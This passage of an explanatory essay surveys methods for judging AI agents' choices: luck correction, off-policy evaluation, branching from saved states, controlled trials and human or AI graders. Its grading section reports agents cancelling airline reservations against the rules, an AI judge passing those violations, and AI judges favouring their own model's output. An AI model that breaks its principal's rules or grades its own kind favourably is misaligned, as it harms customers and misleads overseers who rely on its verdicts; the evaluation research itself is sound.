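After a failure, the evaluator adds 4,600 − 3,000 = $1,600 to the score. After a delivery, the evaluator adds 4,600 − 5,000 = −$400. The corrected scores are $4,800 and $4,700, so the correction removes nearly all the effect of luck.

The corrections average zero, since 0.2 × 1,600 − 0.8 × 400 = 0. This holds for any guesses, because the average guess after the event, weighted by the true probabilities, is exactly the guess before it. A bad guess makes the scores noisier but does not favour or penalise the agent:

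| Guessed value after delivery / failure | Corrected score after delivery | Corrected score after failure | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | $5,100 | $3,200 | $4,720 | $760 |
| $5,000 / $3,000 | $4,700 | $4,800 | $4,720 | $40 |
| $9,000 / $1,000 | $3,500 | $9,600 | $4,720 | $2,440 |

But the probabilities have to be right. If the evaluator thinks the supplier fails 10% of the time when the true figure is 20%, the corrections become +$1,800 and −$200, which raise the score of every agent that uses this supplier by an unearned $200 on average.

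The correction removes the effect of luck but still counts the expected loss from a risky choice. If a second supplier always delivers and leads to a balance of $5,000, the agent that chose the unreliable one still averages $4,720. The expected loss of $280 counts against it whether or not the delivery arrives.

In a task small enough to solve exactly, the evaluator can use the optimal values V* as the guesses. A run's corrected score is then V* at the start minus the step regrets of the agent's actions, with all the environment's luck removed. AIVAT is useful because it still gives an unbiased average when nobody can compute V*.

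AIVAT also corrects for luck in the players' own choices. Good poker players act partly at random, so a player may bluff at a good moment by luck. If the evaluator knows the probabilities behind one player's actions, it can treat those actions as chance events and average over the cards that player might have held. In no-limit Texas hold'em, correcting only for the cards reduced the standard deviation per hand from 26.0 to 21.3 chips. Full AIVAT reduced it to 8.1, so an evaluator needs about a tenth as many hands as with uncorrected results to reach the same precision. AIVAT achieved this even with rough value estimates, which came from a much simplified version of the game.

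The player whose strategy is known can be the opponent, which helps when the agent is a language model whose exact probabilities are unknown. *PokerSkill* (2026) tested language models against a program with a known strategy. AIVAT cut the variance about thirtyfold, so 5,000 hands gave about the same precision as 150,000 hands without it. At $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands, playing 150,000 would have cost $10,500 to $45,000 for each configuration.

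An evaluator who pays for every hand will want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But running an ordinary significance test after each hand and stopping at the first significant result produces far too many false positives. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) combines the luck correction with a test that stays valid whenever the evaluator stops. Its value estimates may be based on earlier hands but must not use the hand they are correcting, because an estimate made after seeing the result could make a bad decision look like bad luck.

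To use the method on a business agent, an evaluator needs a record of the chance events, the true probability of every outcome given what the agent had done, and guesses made without seeing the results. The simulator's builder can usually supply all of this for weather, deliveries and bankruptcies, but not for the replies of suppliers played by language models. In a real business, nobody knows the true probability that a supplier will fail or that a visitor will buy.

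## Can logs show what other permitted choices would have achieved?

To judge a choice, an evaluator needs to know what the alternatives would have produced, but a log records only the result of the action the agent took. Off-policy evaluation is meant to address this problem by estimating the value of one policy from records of another policy's choices. A principal with thousands of logged runs could use it to compare agents without letting an untested one spend any money.

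### Reweighting a log

Suppose an agent can answer each question after either running a free search or buying a report. Over 1,000 logged questions, it picked between the two at random, searching with probability 0.9 and buying with probability 0.1. The 900 searches were worth an average of 5 each, and the 100 reports were worth an average of 8 each after subtracting their price. The principal wants to know the value of a policy that buys a report half the time.

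Importance sampling gives each logged run a weight,

w = probability of the logged action under the new policy / its probability under the old policy,

and estimates the new policy's value as the average of w times the run's value. Each search gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, about 0.56, and each purchase gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The estimate is

(900 × 0.556 × 5 + 100 × 5 × 8) / 1,000 = 6.5,

while the old policy averaged 5.3.

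The 100 purchases are a tenth of the log but carry half of the total weight, which makes the estimate less precise. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 360, so the 1,000 logged runs give an estimate about as precise as 360 runs of the new policy itself would. The effective sample size falls to 100 for a policy that always buys.

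Random variation in the old agent's choices adds further error. If it had happened to buy 110 times instead of 100, the estimated value of always buying would be 8.8 instead of 8. Weighted importance sampling avoids this error by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of runs. This introduces a bias, which disappears as the log grows.

The weights must also use the probability of buying that applied to each question. Suppose half the questions were easy, and the agent bought reports for 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones. The log still contains 100 purchases, 10 on easy questions and 90 on hard ones. If a report is worth 12.5 on an easy question and 7.5 on a hard one, these purchases still average 8, but always buying would average 10. Weighting the easy purchases by 1/0.02 = 50 and the hard ones by 1/0.18 = 5.56 gives the correct value of 10. An evaluator who doesn't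 know that the purchase rates differed would get 8.

### Two chances to be right

Another approach, the direct method, fits a model that predicts the value of each action, then uses its prediction for whatever the new policy would do. If the model is wrong, so is the estimate. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined the two approaches. Their doubly robust estimator starts from the prediction and uses the log to correct it:

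estimate = average of [ predicted value under the new policy + w × (actual value − predicted value of the logged action) ].

In the first version of the example, if the model predicts that a report is worth 7 when it is really worth 8, its estimate for the policy that always buys is 7. The log adds a correction of 100 × 10 × (8 − 7) / 1,000 = 1, which brings the estimate to 8. If the old agent happened to buy 110 times, the corrected estimate would be 8.1, much closer to the true value than the 8.8 from importance sampling, because the weights multiply only the prediction error.

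The estimator also works with wrong probabilities if the predictions are right. In the table, an evaluator who has to guess the old agent's probability of buying sometimes guesses 12.5% instead of 10%, which lowers the weights from 10 to 8.

| Assumed probability of buying | Predicted value of a report | Direct method | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (right) | 7 (wrong) | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
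| 12.5% (wrong) | 8 (right) | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| 12.5% (wrong) | 7 (wrong) | 7.0 | 6.4 | 7.8 |

When the prediction and the weights are both wrong, their errors multiply. If the prediction is 1 too low and the weights are 20% too small, the estimate is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 too low. This holds only if the evaluator fits the predictions and probabilities on separate data from the runs they are used to correct.

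Dudík and colleagues checked the method on nine public classification datasets with known answers. To mimic a log, they kept only one randomly chosen result per item. Importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, and the doubly robust estimates varied less. The direct method was much more biased because its simple linear model fitted the data poorly.

### Why long tasks defeat the method

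In a task with several steps, the weight of a run is the product of the weights at each step. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the doubly robust estimator to such tasks by applying it at each step, starting from the last:

V̂ₜ = predicted value of the situation + wₜ × (rₜ + V̂ₜ₊₁ − predicted value of the logged action),

where rₜ is the value produced at step t and V̂ₜ₊₁ is the estimate for the rest of the run. If the probabilities are right, this estimate is unbiased however bad the predictions are. It can still be far too noisy to use.

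Suppose the new policy always makes one particular choice at each of 20 steps, and the old policy makes the same choice half the time. The chance that a logged run matches the new policy at every step is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. A log of 10,000 runs would probably contain no matching run, and importance sampling would then estimate the new policy's value as zero. A matching run would get a weight of about a million. Even if the old policy made the same choice 90% of the time, only 12% of 20-step runs and 0.5% of 50-step runs would match throughout. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) uses the term "curse of horizon" for this exponential growth in the data needed as the number of steps increases.

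Value that arrives early is easier to estimate because the two policies need to match only up to that point. Estimation is also easier when different histories lead to the same situation, because the evaluator can pool those histories. Neither condition helps much when an agent's success appears only at the end and its next step may depend on anything it has read. Jiang and Li prove that when every history counts as a separate situation, no unbiased method can have lower variance than the doubly robust estimator with perfect predictions. That minimum variance still includes the squared products of the weights.

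This problem can be severe in medical records. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) compared language-model treatment policies with the records of 500 patients treated by clinicians. For a plain language model, the effective sample size was 2.1 patients, and a single patient accounted for 63% of the total weight. The study also fitted a value model, to which the effective sample size does not apply, but the model's error is hard to judge, as with the direct method.

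### What is different about language-model agents

Importance sampling needs the old policy's action probabilities, and operators of language-model agents often have no record of them. The provider may not reveal them, or may have since withdrawn the model.

Recorded probabilities don't help if the agent always does the same thing. Many operators set the model to always choose the most likely next word, so its actions are nearly deterministic. If the agent in the first example had always searched, the log would contain no purchases to reweight. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) treats this as the extreme case of missing evidence, where the old policy gives all actions but one zero probability. Accidental variation from the hardware doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows its probabilities.

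Agents can also word the same action in different ways. Suppose two agents always buy report B, but the first writes "buy B" half the time and "purchase report B" the other half, while the second always writes "buy B". If an evaluator weights the first agent's logged actions by comparing how likely each agent was to write that exact text, half the actions get a weight of 2 and the rest get 0. After 20 such steps, only about one in a million of the first agent's runs appears to match the second agent's choices, although all of them do.

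Software between the model and its tools can also change which action is executed. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a household simulation in which an agent wrote "go to garbagecan 1." The agent was already at the bin, so this command was not available, and the software substituted "go to cabinet 1". The true probability of the executed action is the total probability of every text that the software would have turned into it, which nobody can calculate in practice.

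*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) matches the old and new models' responses by meaning, then uses human labels to correct predicted scores, so it doesn't need action probabilities. This handles differences in wording when the task is to score responses. For a long agent run, the evaluator would also need to know what would happen after a different action.

### Estimates compared with known values

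Liu and colleagues tested off-policy evaluation on agents that answer questions, do simulated science experiments and household chores, and shop online. They also ran the agents in the test environments to find their true values. The logs came from models other than the ones being evaluated. In five of the six tests, they made five versions of one agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones, then checked whether each method ranked the versions correctly. A rank correlation of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and −1 means it is reversed.

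Importance sampling averaged −0.61 and the doubly robust estimator −0.15, even though both used the old model's word probabilities. The weights of different runs spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, and one doubly robust estimate had an absolute value of about 6 × 10²⁰, although the quantity it estimated lies between 0 and 1. Weighted importance sampling averaged 0.48, but part of this came from ties among numbers too small for the computer to represent.

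The researchers' own method, ADWM, averaged 0.82. It is a form of the direct method that trains a "world model" on the logs to predict what the environment will return after each action, then runs the new agent inside that model. The table compares its estimates with the true values for the unaltered agents and for their fully random versions.

| Test | Unaltered agent: true value | Unaltered agent: estimate | Random version: true value | Random version: estimate |
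|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| Science | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.478 |
| Chores, first agent | 0.153 | 0.554 | 0.000 | 0.541 |
| Chores, second agent | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.778 |
| Shopping | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

The estimates are far too high. Their average error over all 25 versions in these five tests is 0.48, while guessing zero every time would have given 0.08. The estimated differences between versions are also wrong. The second chores agent is actually 0.25 better than its random version, but the estimated gap is 0.014, so a principal using these figures would see almost no reason to pay for the better agent.

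The rankings are also less impressive than they look. An evaluator who ignored the logs and assumed that more random actions make an agent worse would have averaged 0.93 on these five tests, compared with 0.82 for ADWM. Liu and colleagues found that one rival method benefited from this assumption. It scored about 0.9 nearly everywhere, but its average fell to 0.10 when they removed the assumption. ADWM also scored 0.81 when ranking ten versions of two question-answering agents, which is a somewhat harder test. But principals usually want to compare two competent agents, and that remains largely untested.

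### What the mandate keeps out of the logs

Missing evidence is harder to fix than noise. Li, Bi and Ding (2026) point out in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* that if the new policy does something the old one never did, more runs of the old policy cannot provide evidence about it.

A mandate creates such gaps by design. If every logged agent obeyed a $10 limit, no run shows what an $11 purchase would have achieved. In the earlier example with three reports, A costs $6 and is worth 9, and B costs $5 and is worth 7. Based on logs of agents that bought one or the other, the pair would be worth 16 if the two values can simply be added. But if A and B contain much the same data, the pair may be worth little more than 9. No permitted purchase can show what the pair is worth, so the logs cannot show whether to raise the limit to $11. A record of rejected requests would show that agents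 tried to buy both, but not whether the principal would have benefited.

Logs are more useful for deciding whether to narrow a mandate. If the principal is thinking of lowering the limit from $10 to $6, the logs may contain many purchases that fit the lower limit, and the evaluator can use them to estimate the value of policies that stay within it. But the logs may have gaps even within the existing mandate. If the old agents always spent most of their money early, the logs contain little evidence about what an agent could do with $8 left near the end.

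### Randomising on purpose

An operator can make future logs more useful by randomising some choices and recording the probability of each option. For example, the model could list the permitted actions it rates about equally good, and software could pick one with known probabilities. The choice is no longer deterministic, and the log contains an item from a list instead of free text, so all three difficulties with language-model agents become manageable.

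The loss from randomising depends on how close the actions are in value. If one is worth 0.4 less than the other and the software picks it half the time, the principal loses 0.2 per decision on average. Limiting the choice to actions that look equally good keeps this loss small, but it leaves no evidence on actions that the agent wrongly considers bad. Randomising at every step of a long task would also make the weights enormous again. If the software randomises between two actions at only one step per run, no weight is above 2, but the evaluator learns only about changing one choice at a time. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) considers a broader version, in which a much more exploratory agent collects the data, and notes that the evaluator must then correct for the difference between the two agents.

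Targeted trials can fill gaps in the log with less data. Li and colleagues choose extra trials that bring the combined data closer to what the new policy would produce. In the first example, the log of 900 searches and 100 purchases had an effective sample size of 360 for a policy that buys half the time. Another 200 runs of the old policy would raise it to about 432, but 200 trials that all buy a report would raise it to 900. Li and colleagues' method handles the harder case in which a trial can reach a situation only by taking the actions that lead to it. It improved estimates in two simulated control tasks and one task using real driving logs, none of which involved language models.

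To compare two policies, the operator can limit randomisation to where they differ. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) estimates the difference between two policies directly, so actions that both would take with the same probability get zero weight.

### Going back to a saved state

In a simulator or a software sandbox, an evaluator can restore a saved state, make the agent take a different action and let it continue. This gives evidence about actions the agent never chose. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) calls a sandbox "forkable" if restarting from a saved state gives the same range of results as continuing the original run would have.

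Testing a different choice from partway through a logged run requires more than the saved conversation. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) also saves the state of the tools and every change they have made. The model's internal state is harder to restore, because feeding the same text back to the model does not exactly recreate it, as *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) points out.

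In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) used branching to check predictions made from logs. She had a small and a larger language model repair software, and stopped each run 30% and 70% of the way through. At each point, she rebuilt the environment and continued once with the same model and once with the other. In 707 of the 708 branches, the rebuilt environment reproduced the recorded return code of every earlier command.

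After an early switch, the new model's first action differed from the logged one about three quarters of the time. When the same model continued, this happened in 35% of branches for the small model and 6% for the larger one. Any log-based prediction that assumes the rest of the run stays the same is therefore wrong almost immediately. (Lin and colleagues could safely replay recorded runs to test cost forecasts because a forecast changes nothing that follows.)

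Gonuguntla then predicted the result of each switch from the new model's own logged run on the same task. The predictions agreed with the branches 97% to 100% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. They missed all three successes that occurred and predicted two that didn't, so always predicting failure would have been more accurate. The models were weak, and five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but these cases show that predictions can be useless even when overall agreement is high.

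One branch is not enough to show the effect of changing a step. Even with the model unchanged and the temperature at zero, over 90% of the small model's branches departed from the original run at some point. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore treats the result of changing a step as a range of outcomes, which the evaluator has to estimate by continuing from the same point many times.

Reusing the same random numbers across branches reduces the number of branches needed, as it does when comparing rival agents in a simulator. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) reuse the random numbers behind the model's later word choices, so that the original run and its branch differ as little as possible apart from the changed action. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many pairs with independent branches, but about twice as many with this method, provided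 the change seldom reverses the result in the wrong direction. The method also reduced the share of decisions credited with the wrong sign from 21.7% with independent branches to 6.9%. It requires control over how the model draws its words, which commercial services may not offer, and works best with tools that always return the same result.

Branching at every step is slow. According to *ProAct* (2026), a fairly small model (4 billion parameters) takes 3 to 6 seconds per step. Comparing two actions at each step of a 20-step run, with ten continuations of each, requires 4,200 steps, which would take 3.5 to 7 hours if run one after another.

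Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, reduce the computation needed by branching at only a random subset of decisions and applying a doubly robust correction. A model first predicts how much better the chosen action is than an alternative. Suppose it predicts 0.2, the true difference is 0, and the software branches at the decision with probability 0.25. If it doesn't branch, the decision keeps its score of 0.2. If it branches and finds no difference, the corrected score is 0.2 + (0 − 0.2)/0.25 = −0.6. The average score is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × (−0.6) = 0, which equals the true difference even though both individual scores are wrong.

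They tested this in a small environment where a program could compute the exact answer for 2,000 decisions. The root-mean-square error was 0.116 for the predictions alone and 0.067 with the corrections. It was slightly lower, 0.065, when the decisions to check were chosen uniformly at random. These errors are much smaller than ADWM's, but the problem is easier because the evaluator can return to the exact situation and see what happens.

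A branch shows how an action turns out when the agent itself makes the remaining choices, while step regret assumes the best possible choices afterwards. For example, if an agent always stops after buying one report, a branch in which it buys report A might yield 9 and one in which it buys report B might yield 7. A perfect agent would buy B and then report C, which would yield 13. The branches correctly show that A is better for this agent as it is, but an evaluator who took them for step regret would wrongly call buying B first a mistake.

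### Controlled trials

In a real business, nobody can return a supplier or a customer to an earlier state. The principal can instead assign whole runs at random to two policies and compare the average results. This method doesn't require action probabilities and works for tasks of any length. However, it puts real money at risk, and it usually shows which policy is better but not which decisions made the difference. Based on the calculation for Vending-Bench, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 63 runs per policy.

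*Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reviews methods for designing a trial, within a budget, to limit the worst-case expected loss from picking the wrong option. If two agents are almost equally good, picking the worse one loses little, so a principal may not need enough runs to tell them apart. The guarantee covers the procedure's average loss over the samples it might draw, so a particular trial can still produce a bad recommendation.

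A trial can also test a wider mandate. The principal could raise the limit from $10 to $16 for a randomly chosen tenth of runs and see whether the agents produce enough extra value to justify the extra spending. The result would apply to those agents and the way they use the money. The principal would also have to accept any losses that the old limit would have prevented.

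## Can people or AI judges grade the choices directly?

Branching a run requires an environment that software can restore, and a controlled trial puts real money at risk. It would be simpler to show the record of a run to a human expert or an AI judge (a language model used as a grader) and ask whether the agent chose well.

Human or AI graders usually judge an agent's choices in one of two ways. They can score a single run against a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether the agent compared prices before buying. Or they can compare two runs of the same task and pick the better one, which is called pairwise grading.

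A rubric works only if its writer knows what a good choice looks like. In the example with three reports and a $10 limit, the writer might award marks for staying within the limit, looking at all three reports and buying the one with the most value per dollar. An agent that buys A would get full marks despite a regret of 4, because the writer made the same mistake as the agent. To catch it, a grader needs the full price list and has to notice that B and C together fit within the limit.

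Pairwise grading doesn't require anyone to define a good choice in advance. A grader comparing a run that bought A with one that bought B can see that A's 9 is higher than B's 7. But the verdict doesn't show how much better A is, or that buying B and C together would have been better than either.

Comparing two options can be much easier than finding the best one. Anyone can add up the costs of two delivery plans and pick the cheaper, but proving that a plan is the cheapest possible can be as hard as finding it. This advantage shrinks when luck affects the costs, because the grader has to compare the plans' average costs and the record contains only what they cost this time.

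Either way, the record may leave out the options the agent passed over. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a Brookings Institution workshop, calls for logs that include the alternatives an agent considered and its reasons. Such a log would help a grader spot a bad comparison, but not an option the agent never thought of, such as buying B and C together.

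### The same decision with a different ending

Graders who know how a decision turned out tend to let the result affect their view of the decision, even when the result was pure luck, which psychologists call outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the quality of thinking behind medical decisions, on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man with chest pain could have a heart operation that would end the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician chose to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

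Success raised the average rating by 0.70 across all the matched cases. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they showed the bias anyway. Four of the eight thought they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had given the successes higher average ratings.

A reader might suspect that a physician whose patient died had missed something. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing to miss. In one case a man had to choose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. Forty participants rated his choice from −30 to 30:

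| His choice | Result of the gamble | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| Gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
| Certain $200 | He would have won $300 | 9.3 |
| Certain $200 | He would have won nothing | 15.1 |

Raters scored the decision to gamble 14 points lower when he lost the spin than when he won. Even when he took the certain money, his rating depended on a spin that had no effect on him.

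The ratings also reflect the graders' own attitudes to risk. In another case, the choice was between a guaranteed $100 and a 50% chance of $200. Both are worth $100 on average, so both choices have zero regret for a principal who cares only about the average. But participants rated the guaranteed money at about 15 and the gamble at about −3, averaged over its two possible results. This 18-point gap is larger than the 12-point difference between the gamble's ratings when it won and when it lost, and hiding the result from the graders would not remove it.

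The original samples were small, but a larger study found the same effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Their ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90.

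Forty-four participants said outcomes should not count, but they still rated the decision higher after a success than after a failure (1.71 against 0.96). Most of the others thought outcomes should count. On a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning "definitely yes", the average answer was above 4 in every group. An evaluator therefore can't assume that graders accept the distinction between a good decision and a good outcome, let alone that they can apply it. Neither study included people who saw no outcome, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from praise for lucky decisions and how much from blame for unlucky ones.

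### Hiding the result

Ending the record at the moment of decision hides the outcome from graders. A run with 20 purchases becomes 20 separate records to grade, because later messages reveal how earlier purchases turned out.

Hiding the result can also remove evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that a grader may be able to infer from an outcome something about what the decision-maker knew. Report D, with the free sample that reveals whether it is useful, is again an example. Suppose half of the agents look at the sample and buy D only if it is useful, while the other half buy D without looking. A grader who can't see whether an agent looked can be certain that it didn't if it bought a worthless report. If the report it bought was useful, there is a 50% chance that it looked. So the grader is right to think less of the agent that bought a worthless report.

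Software can record everything an AI agent reads, so judges with a complete log don't need the outcome to tell whether the agent looked at a piece of information. Judges should therefore lose less information when outcomes are hidden if they are grading AI agents than if they are grading physicians.

Graders also learn the odds from outcomes. One late delivery is weak evidence against a supplier, but 40 late deliveries in 100 orders are strong evidence, and a grader who never learns of them will keep approving orders from that supplier. To preserve this information, an evaluator can estimate the failure rate from all the runs and give it to the graders without revealing how the run they are grading ended. The graders must then also know whether the agent could have found out the rate when it chose.

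When an evaluator can't hide the result, it may help to have graders think about the decision-maker's reasons first. Aiyer and colleagues cite experiments published by Sezer and colleagues in 2016 in which drawing attention to people's intentions reduced outcome bias.

### Grading with a rulebook

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested graders that had written rules to check a run against, a setting where they might be expected to do best. It used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests for an airline and a shop, each with rules about what the agent may do. Im ran 2,160 conversations, scored each with four automatic graders, and compared the scores with human labels for 120 of them. The table shows how often each grader agreed with the final human label, weighted so that the 120 conversations represent the full set.

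| Grader | Information it uses | Request handled correctly | Rules followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | The correct final database and required actions | 81.8% | 65.3% |
| One-line check | Whether the task called for a database change, and whether one happened | 76.6% | 59.5% |
| AI judge | The conversation and tool calls | 58.4% | 67.2% |
| AI judge with rulebook | The same, plus the company's rules | 62.2% | 67.1% |
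| Always answering "yes" | Nothing | 56.8% | 68.8% |

No grader did better at judging whether the agent followed the rules than it would have by answering "compliant" every time. Only 120 conversations were labelled, so the small differences in that column could be due to chance, and the graders may not be worse than that constant answer.

The two people who wrote the labels, one of whom was Im, also had trouble with this question. They agreed on 65.0% of conversations at first. Agreement rose to 74.2% after they settled on a narrower criterion, under which a run is compliant if its final state follows the rules, even if the agent made missteps and corrected them along the way. But by then both were answering "compliant" so often that they would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance (calculated from the kappa of 0.306 that Im reports). The narrower criterion also depends less on the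 agent's choices and more on the final state.

The AI judge missed some serious errors. In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent changed the database when it should have refused, for example by cancelling a reservation against the airline's rules. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it had the rulebook. The benchmark's own scoring and the one-line check caught them all. Asking the judge again would not have helped much, because it repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time.

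This judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old model. Im also tried GPT-5.6 Sol, which passed 6 of the 11 without the rulebook. With the rulebook it passed none of them, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the human labellers considered entirely right. So the rulebook made GPT-5.6 Sol stricter without making it better at telling good runs from bad ones.

AI judges may also have outcome bias. Im cites a 2026 study by Mohammadi in which judges found only 45% of the flaws in runs that had reached the right final answer. We can't tell whether this is outcome bias without knowing what share of the flaws the same judges find when the final answer is wrong.

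These results are discouraging for grading policy quality. Unlike the agent's prohibited actions, which are listed in a rulebook, the best purchase at each step isn't written down anywhere. A grader has to work out which options were open, how likely each was to succeed and what the principal would have gained.

Quality is not always harder to grade than compliance. For example, graders don't need detailed rules to see that an agent with $10 to spend on useful reports should not return without any. Graders probably do better when two choices differ greatly in quality, and some evidence from research proposals supports this.

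### Choosing between research proposals

Graders of a research proposal can't be swayed by its results, because nobody has carried it out yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched that of colleagues 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, the figure was 49%. Agreement was clearly higher, at 68%, only for judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons. When the two scores also differed by at least two points, agreement rose to 83%, though on just 19 comparisons. Experts could therefore agree on clear differences,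 but these were a minority of the comparisons.

Baig and colleagues built their benchmark, published in August 2026, from 92 such clear pairs. They estimate that another expert would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. Of the 19 models they tested, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and the lowest scored about 41%.

That spread is close to what guessing would produce. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average and the worst about 40%. Fable 5 may have been doing more than guessing, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it used more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. Models released after it, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, scored lower, and none of the other 18 models did clearly better than chance.

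Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but on 18 pairs that is only about three more correct answers.

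An evaluator needs far more comparisons from a grader who is right 60% of the time than from one who is right 77% of the time. Suppose one agent makes the better choice in every pair of runs. To have an 80% chance of showing that this agent is better at the usual 5% significance level, the 77% grader needs about 25 pairs and the 60% grader needs about 194. Both figures assume that the grader's errors are independent and don't favour either agent. Grading more pairs would not remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for cautious choices.

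Other research on scientific judgment has found similar results. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that independent reviewers of papers submitted to 46 conferences agreed 61% of the time. The best ready-made AI judge matched scientists' ratings of feasibility, probability and novelty 49% to 55% of the time. Judges trained on such ratings did 14 points better on average, exceeding the reviewers' 61%. AI judges can therefore learn to predict expert opinion, but they will presumably also learn any mistakes the experts share.

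All these tests use human opinion as the answer key. SoundnessBench (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) largely does too. It tests whether models can recognise an unsound research plan before anyone spends time or computing power on it. Its labels for 1,099 proposals come from reviewers, and experts who read only the proposals also judged 327 of them. *TasteVal* (2026) avoids opinion by giving AI systems a fixed computing budget, letting them choose experiments, and comparing their results with those of human experts. Because it judges choices by their results, luck can again affect the scores.

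### Finished work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They graded what Epoch's staff and clients would receive, using the standards the organisation expects of people. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results for six models. Graders marked the work by hand, and no model met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

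These grades are mostly for finished work, which can be poor because the model chose badly or because it carried out a good plan badly. A few findings do concern choices. On research tasks, models relied on their first attempts and reused existing ideas, which suggests that they stopped too soon. But to count that as regret, an evaluator would have to know how much of the budget another attempt would have used and how much it would have improved the result. A model with very little budget left might be right to submit its first draft.

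Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. This fault seems to be getting worse. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 well-known language model experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Most of the effects had weakened or disappeared. AI judges' preference for longer answers had weakened, but their preference for their own output was one of only three effects that had grown stronger.

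Self-preference is especially harmful in pairwise grading. Suppose two agents are equally good, but the judge runs on the same model as one of them and picks that agent 60% of the time. That lead could easily be chance over 20 comparisons, but over 500 it would look like firm evidence that the judge's own model makes better choices. An evaluator can check for this bias by having a judge from another developer grade the same pairs.

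### Testing graders against a known best choice

None of these experiments can show whether a grader detects regret, because none checks graders' verdicts against a known best action. On tau2-bench and in Epoch's test, the graders judged completed runs or finished work. On TASTE they judged choices, but a verdict counted as correct if it matched another expert's preference.

An evaluator could find out by using tasks that a solver can work through exactly, with the solver's results as a hidden answer key. The evaluator would show graders the same choice with different results, as Baron and Hershey did, and different choices with the same result. Report D, at its original odds and without the sample, is enough for a small version. Buying B and C is the best choice, and buying D has a regret of 5 whether or not D turns out to be useful. Here are invented grades out of 10 from a grader with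 a strong outcome bias:

| Purchase | Regret | Grade if D is useful | Grade if D is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| D | 5 | 9 | 2 |

A perfect grader would give each purchase the same grade in both columns. This one gives its highest grade to a lucky gamble. But D is useful only one time in five, so over many runs buying B and C averages 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.4 and buying D averages 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4, which ranks the two policies correctly.

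That is a limited success, because the evaluator could have reached the same ranking without paying for a grader, by adding up the value of what each agent delivered. Grading is worth the cost only if it provides information about a run that the result doesn't, and a test on solved tasks could measure how much it provides.

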